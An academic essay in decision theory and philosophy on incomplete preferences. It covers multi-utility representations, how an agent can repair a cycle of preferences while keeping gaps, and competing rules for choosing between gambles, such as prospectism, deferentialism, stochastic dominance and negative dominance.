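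Nau prefers a direct axiom, strong state-independence. Suppose a weak preference between two gambles still holds when we mix in a swap of prizes that takes effect only if some event happens. The axiom says that the preference also holds when the same swap is tied to any other event, if we reduce the swap's weight to allow for how far apart the probabilities of the two events might be. Applying the axiom once raises the agent's lowest value for the ticket from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeated applications bring it towards 0.564. Nau proves that with this axiom every extremal preference has an agreeing pair, so for any gamble, some probability-utility pair attains the lowest value to which the agent is committed. The agent then weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every pair ranks it at least as high. The axiom also meets the demand raised by the example of the extra unit, since anyone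 who wants a rational agent to make forced comparisons can now defend a rule that applies to the incomplete ranking itself.

Even then, an average of two probability-utility pairs need not be a pair. Nau takes an example from Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane with two states and a middling prize. One pair gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the prize a utility of 0.1. The other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Averaging the two functions gives the first state a probability of 0.2, but makes the prize worth 0.325 in the first state and about 0.231 in the second. If the agent also insists that the prize is strictly better than 0.1 and strictly worse than 0.4, it excludes both original pairs, and no probability-utility pair agrees with its strict preferences, even though they satisfy all the axioms that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane impose. Nau avoids such cases by starting from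 weak preferences and assuming a stronger continuity axiom.

Duarte (2026) faces the same problem in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, where the prizes are possible results of quantum measurements. Even if the agent's ranking as a whole is state-independent, the individual functions in the set may not be, so Duarte assumes that each function is state-independent. This makes the representation possible, but an assumption about the functions is harder to defend as a rule of rationality than one about preferences.

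In the 2017 edition of his book, Bradley uses Jeffrey's theory, in which the objects of preference are propositions. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a woman hears that she has got a job in either Leeds or York. The Leeds job has desirability 6 and the York job 9. If Leeds is twice as likely as York, the news has desirability 7, and if York is twice as likely as Leeds, it has desirability 8. If she can't rule out either of these probabilities, she has a preference gap between the news and a firm offer with desirability 7.5, even though her tastes are exact.

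Bradley represents an agent like this by a set of pairs, each a probability function with a desirability function, and bases the representation on coherent extendability. An agent's preferences are coherently extendable if at least one pair fits them, so extendability corresponds to one-way agreement. Two-way agreement also requires the agent to have made every forced comparison, because if the set contains every pair that fits, all its members agree on those comparisons. If the agent has not made them all, the set describes the preferences it is committed to, which go beyond the ones it has.

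*Revising incomplete attitudes* uses sets of permissible probability and desirability functions to describe how people make up their minds and withdraw opinions. In this model, an agent drops some functions when it settles a question and adds some back when it suspends an opinion. Suppose the agent in the career example decides that A+ is better than B but stays undecided between A and B. It drops v and every other function that does not score A+ above B. It can keep u and u + v, which rank A and B differently.

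### What the set is evidence of

Every transitive ranking has a multi-utility representation, so we cannot infer from one how the agent reached its preferences, or that u and v stand for an inner lawyer and an inner clarinettist who disagree. We also cannot count inner agents by counting functions, since u and v, the same set with u + v added, and some infinite sets all describe the same preferences.

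The same functions can also describe different agents, depending on how we combine them. Suppose an agent weakly prefers one option to another when at least one function, rather than every function, scores it at least as high. Under this rule, u and v make B tie with both A and A+, while A+ still beats A. This is the complete but intransitive ranking that the dollar test could not exclude. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025) studies preferences that combine the two rules, and these can be described with "multiple selves" in two ways. In one description, a self endorses an option only if all of that self's probability distributions favour it, and the agent prefers the option if at least one self endorses it. In the other, a self needs only one favourable distribution to endorse an option, but the agent prefers the option only if every self endorses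 it. The two descriptions use different selves but give identical preferences, so we could not tell from the preferences which description, if either, is true of the agent.

Sometimes the utility functions in a set do belong to different parties, but we know that from something other than the set. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) uses multi-utility representations for social choices, such as those about a pandemic, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), each individual and the social planner has a set of utility functions, and a person reserves judgement when two of her functions conflict. A set of functions can therefore describe one person as easily as a committee.

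The sides of the dispute over completeness need different readings of the set. One function that agrees one way with the agent's preferences is enough to show that the agent's gaps are coherent, and nobody has to claim that the agent has this function in mind. Someone who holds that the gap is part of the agent's outlook, for example because neither career is better and they are not equally good, needs two-way agreement and a descriptive reading. The set then describes a state of mind with gaps, and no member is the agent's true ranking. If one were, the agent would have complete preferences but be unsure what they are, which is how Regan understood such cases.

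A defender of completeness can instead read the functions in the set as candidates from which the agent must choose. This reading requires a narrower set, because the agent could not adopt some of the functions while keeping its strict preferences and obeying the axioms. Examples are u over gambles and functions that value a bicycle differently depending on which horse wins. The defender also needs a separate argument that the agent must choose.

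The argument that an agent's conflicting parts would bargain until no gaps remained depends on the most literal reading of the set, in which each utility function belongs to a party that can trade. But the preferences don't determine the terms of any trade, because we can rescale each function separately without changing the preferences the set describes. If the parties settle by adding their scores, for example, u + v ranks B between A+ and A, while u + 10v ranks B first.

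## Repairing a cycle of preferences: which gaps stay open

A set of utility functions can describe any transitive ranking, however many gaps it has, but not a strict cycle. Suppose a tenant comparing three flats prefers X to Y because X is cheaper, Y to Z because Y is nearer her work, and Z to X because Z is quieter. By Suzumura's theorem these preferences have no completion, so she fails even coherent extendability. She has to change at least one of these preferences, and what she changes determines which gaps she can keep.

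### Why adding comparisons cannot remove a cycle

The tenant could keep viewing and ranking flats, but filling gaps only adds comparisons, so it can never remove a cycle. Any larger ranking that contains the three original comparisons also contains the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X, so it has no completion either.

Softening her preference for Z over X to a tie would not break the cycle. She would still judge X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z at least as good as X. The tie would only add the judgment that X is at least as good as Z. Softening two of the preferences fails for the same reason. Softening all three removes the strict cycle, but only because she now treats the three flats as equally good, though she had preferred one to the other in every pair.

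A gap, by contrast, is two noes. If she withdraws her preference for Z over X, she removes the yes that closes the loop.

### What each repair leaves open

Suppose she withdraws only her preference for Z over X. She still prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so the only complete ranking of the three flats that fits her remaining preferences is X, then Y, then Z. The smallest repair therefore commits her to preferring X to Z, the opposite of the preference she gave up.

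In a cycle, a chain of preferences ranks each option above every other. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If she gives up only her preference for Z over X, the other two still rank X above Z. To keep the gap between X and Z open, she must also change her mind about X and Y or about Y and Z.

If she also gives up her preference for Y over Z, her only remaining preference is for X over Y. Z can then go in any of five places, just as the clarinet could in the choice between two careers.

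| What she gives up | What she keeps | Completions | Open gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over X | X over Y, Y over Z | 1 | None |
| Z over X, Y over Z | X over Y | 5 | X and Z, Y and Z |
| All three preferences | Nothing | 13 | All three pairs |

The second withdrawal opens a gap between Y and Z, which she may not have wanted. She can avoid this only by reversing a preference. If she withdraws her preference for Z over X and decides that she prefers Y to X, then Y comes first and only the gap between X and Z stays open, with three completions.

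In longer cycles, giving up one preference settles even more comparisons. Take a hundred options, each preferred to the next and the last preferred to the first. If the agent gives up one of these preferences, the other 99 form a chain that forces 4,851 comparisons she has not made. If she gives up two, the cycle splits into two chains. Options in the same chain still have a forced order, but every pair from different chains is open. The number of possible completions also depends on which two she gives up. A cycle of four options can split into two chains of two, which leaves 13 completions, or into a chain of three and a single option, which leaves 7.

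The tenant may also have a fourth option, a houseboat W, which she has not been able to compare with any of the flats. No chain of preferences leads to or from W, so W is not part of the cycle, and she can repair the cycle without ranking W. After the smallest repair, W can go in any of seven places around X, Y and Z, and the gaps between W and all three flats are still open. The repair forces comparisons only among the options in the cycle, so an agent that repairs a conflict does not have to fill all its gaps, whatever it might gain by filling them.

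This depends on W having no connection to the cycle. If she had preferred W to X, the choice of repair would affect W too. If she then gave up her preference for Z over X, W would rank above all three flats, because X would rank above Y and Z. If she instead gave up her preference for X over Y, X would rank last, and the gaps between W and the other two flats would stay open.

### What the three requirements still ask of her

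Opponents of completeness may require only that a completion exists. They may also require that the agent make every forced comparison (acceptance), or that it take one completion as its own ranking (adoption). How the tenant fares under each requirement depends on which repair she chose.

| Requirement | After giving up Z over X | After giving up Z over X and Y over Z |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nothing more | Nothing more |
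| Acceptance | Prefer X to Z | Nothing more |
| Adoption | Prefer X to Z, and place W in one of seven positions | Choose one of 31 rankings of all four |

Under acceptance, the wish to change little conflicts with the wish to keep a gap. Perhaps the tenant withdrew her preference for Z over X because she decided that she could not weigh quiet against rent. That gives her no reason to prefer X to Z, but acceptance requires her to do so unless she also gives up one of her other two preferences. If only existence bound her, she could keep both of those preferences and the gap. Bradley excuses people for leaving forced comparisons unmade because their time is limited, but that excuse is weak here, since she has just been thinking about these three flats.

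Whether an agent who wants to change as little as possible ends up with a complete ranking of the options in her cycle depends on how we measure change. Suppose we count every yes or no that differs from her original answers. If she withdraws Z over X and then accepts X over Z, two answers change. Two also change if she withdraws both Z over X and Y over Z. For the cycle of a hundred options, withdrawing one preference and making every forced comparison changes 4,852 answers, while withdrawing every second preference changes only 50 and forces no new comparisons.

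A defender of the smallest repair can reply that only withdrawing a preference counts as a loss, because someone who forms a view where she had none gives nothing up. This is reasonable for options she had never compared, but less convincing for X and Z, where she had a preference and ends up with the opposite one.

### Which preference to give up

If someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, the cycle shows that at least one preference must change, but not which one. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) make this point in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* against economists who want to correct people's mistaken choices for them. They explain that such an economist needs evidence that a specific preference came from an error, such as a failure of attention, which the cycle itself does not provide.

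Their main case is Leonard Savage's change of mind. In Paris in 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose within two pairs of gambles. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Together, these preferences violated an axiom of his own theory. After looking at the gambles another way, he came to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote of this reversal that "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

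Savage faced the same trade-off as the tenant. If he had withdrawn only his preference for Gamble 4, the axiom and his preference for Gamble 1 would have required him to prefer Gamble 3. To keep a gap between Gambles 3 and 4, he would have had to give up his preference for Gamble 1 too.

### Can an agent reason its way out?

On Broome's account, reasoning only adds to the attitudes a person already holds, so it is unclear how anyone could give up a preference through reasoning. In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich and colleagues establish what such reasoning can achieve. They start from a theory of rationality, which they define as a collection of sets of attitudes that count as fully rational. A set of attitudes is consistent if some rational set contains it, and closed if it includes every attitude it entails, meaning every attitude shared by all the rational sets that contain it. It is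 complete if it contains some rational set, so that the agent could become rational by dropping attitudes.

The last condition differs from completeness of preferences. Suppose a theory demands a complete and transitive ranking of the three flats. The tenant with the cycle has compared every pair, but she is not complete in the condition's sense, because dropping any of her preferences leaves a pair unranked. If she preferred X to Z as well as Z to X, she would be complete, since she could drop her preference for Z over X and be left with a full ranking. (The definition treats each preference as a separate attitude, so a confused agent can hold both.) If the theory doesn't require people to have preferences, even someone with none counts as complete.

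Their theorem concerns what a fixed stock of rules can achieve for every agent, whatever attitudes the agent starts with.

| Condition | Can reasoning achieve it for every agent? |
|---|---|
| Closedness | Yes, and without making any consistent agent inconsistent |
| Consistency | No |
| Completeness | Only by making some consistent agents inconsistent |
| Full rationality | No |

Reasoning can achieve consistency or full rationality only under a theory that counts every set of attitudes as consistent. The result for completeness doesn't apply if the theory lets an agent have no attitudes at all, as many standard theories do, because every agent is then already complete.

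Reasoning adds attitudes without removing any, so it cannot achieve consistency, just as adding comparisons cannot remove a cycle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, derive the ban on preference cycles as a consistency requirement and prove that no set of reasoning rules achieves any such requirement.

Reasoning before the repair makes the tenant's position worse. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras, 2022) shows that people can reason in preferences by using the word "rather", as when someone who would rather bike than walk, and rather walk than drive, concludes that she would rather bike than drive. If the tenant applies this rule to each pair of preferences in her cycle, she derives X over Z, Y over X, and Z over Y. She now prefers each flat to each of the others. No rational set contains her preferences, so by the definition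 above they entail every possible attitude, and she would be closed only if she held them all.

Once she has given up Z over X, she can reason by the same rule from X over Y and Y over Z to X over Z, which is the forced comparison. Reasoning can therefore satisfy acceptance. If the theory requires only that preferences be consistent and closed, she is then fully rational, even with her three gaps with the houseboat.

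If the theory also requires complete preferences, a consistent agent may be unable to reason its way to full rationality. For example, if an agent already prefers Y to Z and Z to X, the rule "always prefer X to Y" gives it the same cycle the tenant started with. Dietrich and colleagues show that always preferring Y to X, or always declaring a tie, causes the same problem for other agents.

They suggest that this may count against completeness. If a person's existing attitudes give her no way to reason to any particular preference between two options, one may doubt that rationality requires her to have one. This argument is not enough, because reasoning cannot remove a cycle either, and they call it uncontroversial that rationality requires many kinds of consistency. If rationality could require only what Broome's kind of reasoning can achieve, the ban on cycles would have to be dropped along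 with completeness. A better argument would be that the tenant's own preferences show that something is wrong with her cycle, whereas none of her attitudes count against her having no view on the houseboat.

### How a conflicting preference can disappear

People do get rid of conflicting attitudes, and Dietrich, Staras and Sugden suggest three ways in which reasoning can help without itself removing them. It can undermine someone's grounds for an attitude, which then fades. It can produce a new attitude that conflicts with an old one, so that the old one lapses. Or a preference formed by conscious reasoning can displace one that arose automatically.

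In the last of these, the tenant reasons from X over Y and Y over Z to X over Z. If her preference for Z over X was only a first impression from a quiet afternoon viewing, the new preference may replace it, leaving her with a full ranking of the three flats and no gap. But she could as easily have started from Y over Z and Z over X, concluded that she prefers Y to X, and lost her preference for X over Y. So the preference she loses may depend on where she happened to start or on which preference was weakest, and neither shows that it was the mistaken one.

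Some philosophers and logicians count dropping an attitude as reasoning. On Daniel Drucker's account, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss, someone who is convinced by an argument that it is not raining also reasons her way out of believing that it is. Formal theories of belief revision likewise let an agent drop beliefs when she gets new information. If the tenant can reason like this, she can reason her way out of her cycle, but she still needs some basis for choosing which preference to drop.

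### Picking one conclusion

A person may also face several acceptable conclusions and pick one. Dietrich and Staras discuss a traveller who intends to visit Venice and thinks the boat and the train are equally good ways to get there. If she follows one rule that leads to the boat and another that leads to the train, she may end up intending to take both. They describe several ways she could avoid this, such as intending to take one or the other and letting some automatic process narrow it down, or remembering, when she starts to reason again, that she has already settled on the boat. Their formal model represents all of these ways by a rule that has several possible conclusions and applies only while the agent holds none of those conclusions.

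With rules of this kind, reasoning can fill gaps without causing conflict, but picking can still create a cycle. This happens if an agent prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and picks X over Y. The agent can avoid this if, before each pick, it makes every comparison that its existing preferences force. Its ranking is then transitive, so every remaining gap is open, and it can fill the next one in either direction. The tenant could fill her three gaps involving the houseboat this way.

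Picking would not have helped her with the original cycle. A rule that allows several conclusions still only adds an attitude, so an agent that reasons this way can fill all its preference gaps and still be unable to remove any conflicts.

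## Choosing between gambles when preferences have gaps

An agent that keeps its gaps may still have to choose between gambles on the options it has not compared. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare showed that such a choice can be awkward even when the agent knows all the probabilities.

Suppose again that the agent has a preference gap between law (A) and the clarinet (B), and that adding a dollar to either career does not close it. Someone flips a coin to decide which career's contract goes into which of two closed boxes. The agent sees a dollar added to the right-hand box and may then take one of the boxes.

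| Coin | Left-hand box | Right-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B+ |
| Tails | B | A+ |

A+ and B+ are the two careers with the dollar added. Philosophers call the case opaque sweetening, because the agent can see the added dollar but not which career it was added to.

Must the agent take the right-hand box? On any completion of its preferences that ranks gambles by expected utility, the right-hand box is worth ½u(A+) + ½u(B+), which is more than the left-hand box's ½u(A) + ½u(B). But if the agent looked inside the boxes, it would find either A and B+ or B and A+, and it has no preference between the two prizes in either case.

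### One completion or several

Hare described a rule for each answer. Under prospectism, which he cautiously preferred, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion. In a choice among A, A+ and B for certain, the agent may take A+ or B but not A, because only A+ and B rank first on some completion. In the puzzle, the agent must take the right-hand box. An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and prospectism treats options with the same prospect alike, whichever states their outcomes occur in. Weirich defended a very similar rule.

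Under the rival rule, deferentialism, the agent may use a different completion for each state, as long as they share a common scale. For heads, it can use one on which law is much better than the clarinet, and for tails, one on which the clarinet is much better than law. The left-hand box then holds the better career in both states, by a margin worth more than a dollar, so the agent may take it. The rule is named for the idea that the agent may defer to what it would think if it knew how the coin had landed.

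The two rules give different results for a forced comparison. An agent with no preference between the boxes meets the existence condition because its preferences have completions, but it fails acceptance because every completion ranks the right-hand box first.

### Comparing the boxes state by state

Bales and colleagues side with the state-by-state comparison. They call an option competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than what any alternative would have given. Their test for decision rules meant for agents with gaps, Competitiveness, is that the rule must always permit choosing a competitive option. The left-hand box is competitive because the agent prefers neither B+ to A nor A+ to B. Prospectism forbids choosing it, and so fails the test.

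The criterion applies only if the agent's choice does not affect how likely the states are. Sheltering from an air raid makes survival more likely, so someone who hears the siren cannot justify skipping the shelter by reasoning that she will either die or survive and would rather skip it in both cases.

Hare had argued for the right-hand box by comparing the original puzzle with a game that has only one box. A coin decides whether the box holds A or B, and the agent may take it with or without a dollar. The agent must obviously take the dollar. These two options have the same prospects as the two boxes in the puzzle, so if prospects determine what is permissible, the agent must take the dollar there too.

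Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar is obligatory in the one-box game because it improves the outcome in every state, whatever the odds. They test this by replacing the coin with a die. If the single box holds A on a six and B otherwise, the agent should still take the dollar. But suppose that, in the two-box game, A goes into the right-hand box on a six and into the left-hand box otherwise. Prospectism now permits taking the left-hand box, because it offers a ⅚ chance of law and the right-hand box only ⅙. They think this shows that the one-box game gives prospectism little support. But a prospectist can accept this result. With the coin, the left-hand box offers no better chance of anything, whereas with the die it offers a much better chance of one career and a much worse chance of the other. An agent that cannot weigh the two careers against each other has no way to assess that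 difference.

Hare also argued that the agent knows of a reason to take the right-hand box, the dollar, and of no reason to take the left-hand one. Bales and colleagues answer with a story about a charity that helps a woman who has lost everything in a fire. The charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes. On heads, the left-hand box holds the casual voucher and a suit. She wants that combination far more than anything else on offer, so she should take the left-hand box. Yet both boxes offer a chance of each voucher and a chance of a suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar, so counting reasons item by item would lead her to take the right-hand box. The example shows that this way of counting can fail,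 because some goods are worth more in combination. In Hare's puzzle, however, the dollar is worth about as much with one career as with the other, so the example does little to show that the dollar isn't a reason to take the right-hand box there.

Bales and colleagues also find a stronger rule attractive. If some options are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show what happens when an agent builds its preferences on this idea, preferring one gamble to another if it does better in some state and worse in none. Take three equally likely states:

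| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble does better than the second in state 1, and the agent has a preference gap between their outcomes in the other two states. In the same way, the second does better than the third in state 2, and the third does better than the first in state 3. The agent's strict preferences would therefore form a cycle, so they could not be completed. Competitiveness itself avoids the cycle because it permits choices without requiring any preference.

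### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson argue for taking the dollar on different grounds from Hare's. Their principle, stochastic dominance, requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Anyone who wants money should take the first, even though the second pays more on tails. The right-hand box likewise gives a half chance of A+ in place of A and a half chance of B+ in place of B.

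Francis and Gustafsson use the usual definition of dominance, on which one gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome more likely. Lederman (2023) notes in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that this definition goes wrong for incomplete preferences, and credits the point to Jeffrey Russell. Suppose a third career is slightly better than both law and the clarinet. By the usual definition, a coin toss between that career and death dominates a toss between law and the clarinet. Both tosses give a half chance of something at least as good as law, and likewise for the clarinet, but only the first can yield something as good as the third career. The repaired definition divides both gambles into equally likely parts and matches them one to one. Each part of the dominating gamble must be at least as good as its match,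 and at least one must be better. The toss with death fails this test because death is worse than either law or the clarinet. The right-hand box passes, since we can match A+ with A and B+ with B.

One argument against stochastic dominance is that the agent may defer to its better-informed self, who would have no preference between the boxes. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference does not work in general. Suppose both boxes hold A and one also holds a dollar, but the agent doesn't know which. It knows that with full information it would prefer one of the boxes, yet it should be indifferent now. Or suppose it can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a winning bet pays $1 while a losing one costs $3. With full information it would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but without that information it should decline both. Someone who defends taking the left-hand box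 has to explain why the agent may defer to its informed self's lack of preference when deference fails in these other cases.

Their positive argument adds a third outcome, such as a long prison sentence, that is worse than either career in every respect the agent cares about. They assume that the agent does not mind whether a coin toss gives it law on heads and prison on tails or the reverse, and likewise for the clarinet and prison. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets the agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

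| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Clarinet | Prison |
| 2 | Prison | Clarinet | Law |
| 3 | Clarinet | Prison | Law |
| 4 | Clarinet | Law | Prison |

1. Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between prison and one of the careers. The agent does not mind such swaps, so it is indifferent between neighbouring gambles.
2. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
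3. Those two have the same outcome in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. It therefore does not mind whether it gets law in state 1 and the clarinet in state 2 or the reverse.
4. The agent is then indifferent between the left-hand box and an imaginary box that holds B on heads and A on tails. The right-hand box beats the imaginary box by a dollar in both states, so the agent must prefer it to the left-hand box.

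The best reply is that swaps with prison can matter. A deferentialist can say that the agent prefers law to prison, but that her preferences don't settle by how much. If different completions may apply in different states, law may count for more on heads than on tails, so the agent need not be indifferent about which side of the coin leads to law. This reply is consistent, and it blocks the argument's first step.

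The reply has an unwelcome consequence even when the agent has no gaps among the outcomes at stake. Lederman imagines a collector, Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks in different ways. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks, but she has no settled rate of exchange between them. Someone offers her a coin toss in which she gains a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. Only matchsticks are at stake, and she can rank any two piles of matchsticks, yet deferentialism permits her to refuse. It lets her evaluate heads with a completion that weights matchsticks at 1/1000, so the gain counts for 0.1, and tails with one that weights them at 999/1000, so the loss counts for 0.999.

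Other rules that meet Competitiveness have a similar problem. Suppose Mira has a gap between what she has now and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between what she has now and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She can choose between these tosses:

- heads loses her four matchsticks, and tails gains her four matchsticks;
- heads loses her two marbles, and tails gains her four marbles.

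If she is neutral about risk, the first toss is worth nothing to her and the second is worth a free marble, so she should prefer the second. But there is no state in which she prefers what the second toss gives her, so Competitiveness permits her to take the first. I think this is a better objection to Competitiveness than the original example with the boxes, because it needs only the ordinary treatment of gambles on a single good.

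Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, finds the usual dominance objection to prospectism too quick, but nevertheless argues that prospectism faces a more serious problem. According to Francis and Gustafsson, Doody holds that an agent may choose an option that does better in some state and worse in none. Prospectism breaks this rule too. In the cycle above, all three gambles have the same prospect. If we add a cent to every outcome of the second gamble, prospectism requires the agent to take it over the first, even though the first is still better in state 1 and not worse in the others. A prospectist can answer that the same reasoning, applied to each pair in turn, favours each of the three gambles over one of the others.

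### When no prize is better

Stochastic dominance favors the right-hand box because the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, even though the outcomes in each pair come up in different states. In Lederman's main puzzle, the agent prefers no prize in one gamble to any prize in the other. He proposes negative dominance, the principle that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. This principle ignores which outcome occurs in which state, so it allows the agent to prefer the right-hand box, while Competitiveness rules that preference out. Every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies negative dominance.

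Suppose a holidaymaker can have ten days by the sea (P), ten days in the mountains (Q), or four days of each (M). Every extra day in either place is worth as much to her as the one before, and she doesn't mind changing hotels, but she has no rate at which she would trade days in one place for days in the other. One utility function counts her days by the sea and another counts her days in the mountains.

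| Option | Sea days | Mountain days |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 |
| M | 4 | 4 |
| Even toss between P and Q | 5 on average | 5 on average |

She has a gap between P and M, because P scores higher on the first function and M on the second. She also has a gap between Q and M. The toss scores higher than M on both functions, so if these functions represent her preferences among gambles, she must prefer the toss to M. But she prefers neither P nor Q to M, so preferring the toss violates negative dominance.

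Lederman finds this preference baffling in someone who does not enjoy gambling for its own sake. She cannot decide among the three holidays, yet she has a clear choice between one of them and a coin toss between the other two. He attributes the problem to averaging, which leaves out the fact that she gets many days in one place only by getting none in the other.

The conflict also arises without describing Mira with a set of utility functions. In Lederman's version, she again has preference gaps between her present collection and each of the trades above, and she is neutral about risk.

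1. She is indifferent between her present collection and a toss that gains or loses her four matchsticks. The same goes for a toss that gains or loses her four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between her present collection and a roll of a four-sided die whose results are four matchsticks gained, four matchsticks lost, four marbles gained and four marbles lost.
3. Improve the two losing results, by adding four marbles to the loss of matchsticks and four matchsticks to the loss of marbles. She now prefers the die to what she has.
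4. Two of the die's four results gain her four marbles, one at a cost of four matchsticks and one at no cost. Together they are worth as much to her as gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. By the same reasoning, the other two are worth as much as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles.
5. By independence, she is indifferent between the die and an even toss between those two trades. So she prefers the toss to her present collection, though she prefers neither trade to it.

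Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the conflict remains even if the agent values each extra item less than the last, or dislikes risk in gambles on a single good. It also remains if the agent accepts some trades when the terms are good enough.

Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. In their example, a job offers either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both goods linearly would presumably prefer the fixed package to the toss, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the toss's possible outcomes. They think a choice should answer to the considerations that make outcomes attractive, such as pay and free time, and say negative dominance involves an "overall-ranking fetish". Lederman makes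 a similar charge against those who reject negative dominance, that they must value gambles for features none of the prizes has. I find Francis and Gustafsson more persuasive here, because the fixed package offers more expected pay and more expected free time, which gives the agent a reason to prefer it whether or not she can rank the individual prizes.

The preference for the toss also looks less odd once we ask which holiday she might choose from all three. If a sea day has a weight of w and a mountain day a weight of 1 − w, then P scores 10w, Q scores 10 − 10w, and M always scores 4. M beats P only when w is below 0.4 and beats Q only when w is above 0.6, so it never beats both. Prospectism therefore permits M when the only alternative is P, or the only alternative is Q, but forbids it when both are available. Lederman considers a similar rule of Levi's and finds this pattern implausible,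 since an option that is acceptable against each rival should be acceptable against both. But the pattern can be explained by the fact that, whatever rate of exchange she adopted, one of the longer holidays would suit her better than the compromise.

### Two people and one coin

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses negative dominance in a general argument against gaps. The 2025 version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, relies on the same two central principles. The argument is about which outcomes are better, but it also applies to an agent's preferences if the agent prefers what is better for the people affected.

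Suppose that, for both Ann and Ben, life as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than life as a clarinetist, nor equally good, and that an extra dollar would not change this. A single coin flip decides both their careers, under one of two lotteries.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann law, Ben clarinet | Ann clarinet, Ben law |
| Second | Ann law plus a dollar, Ben law | Ann clarinet, Ben clarinet |

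The first lottery gives Ann an even chance of law or the clarinet. The second gives her the same chances, plus a dollar if she gets law. Ben has an even chance of each career under both. By a weak Pareto principle, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one, so the second lottery is better.

If Ann and Ben both become lawyers, the result differs from each outcome of the first lottery in only one person's career. Tarsney and colleagues assume that when two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and neither life is better nor are they equally good, the same is true of the outcomes. Ann's dollar is too small to change this, and the same reasoning applies if both play the clarinet. No outcome of the second lottery is therefore better than any outcome of the first, and by negative dominance the second lottery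 is not better. The two principles contradict each other, so on this argument the lives must be comparable.

The same argument applies beyond careers. If we replace the clarinet with non-existence, it counts against the view that adding a person to the world can make it neither better nor worse nor equally good. If we replace Ann and Ben with groups, it counts against gaps between, for example, higher total welfare and a more equal distribution. Tarsney and colleagues also show that, given a few further assumptions, if all outcomes are comparable, then so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

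### What a defender of gaps can give up

Each way of choosing between gambles gives up a different principle.

| Principle | Prospectism | Deferentialism | Lederman's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive options are always permissible | No | Yes | No |
| Stochastic dominance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negative dominance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Yes | No | No |

On Lederman's alternative, an agent values a gamble at its average when they can rank all its prizes against one another, and otherwise relies on stochastic dominance. He proves that this is consistent with negative dominance. But then his argument about Mira's die must fail somewhere, most plausibly at the last step, where she replaces part of a gamble with something she values equally. He admits that he cannot explain why that step should fail. The usual reason for dropping independence is that rational people may dislike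 risk, but that doesn't explain why someone neutral about risk must violate it.

Another way out of the two-person argument is to give up the weak Pareto principle. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would give it up. One reason to do so is that people gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. Another is that some egalitarians care about equal outcomes, not only equal chances. But neither reason has anything to do with gaps, and anyone who thinks that what matters is how things go for each person will find the principle hard to give up.

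Tarsney and colleagues think it is most natural for a defender of gaps to reject negative dominance. They offer a weaker replacement, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The second lottery passes this test. On any completion that ranks law at least as high as the clarinet, the outcome in which both become lawyers is better than either outcome of the first lottery, because of Ann's dollar. On any other completion, the outcome in which both play the clarinet is better. The holidaymaker's toss also passes, since either P or Q is better than M at every rate of exchange.

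They also give an independent reason to doubt that negative dominance and the Pareto principle both hold without exception. They construct a lottery with infinitely many possible results. Each possible person, if she exists, has a two-thirds chance of a good life and a one-third chance of an equally bad one, but in every result the bad lives outnumber the good by one. Swapping the good and bad lives gives a second lottery that is worse for each person but certain to have a better total. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, the two principles conflict even though this ranking has no gaps.

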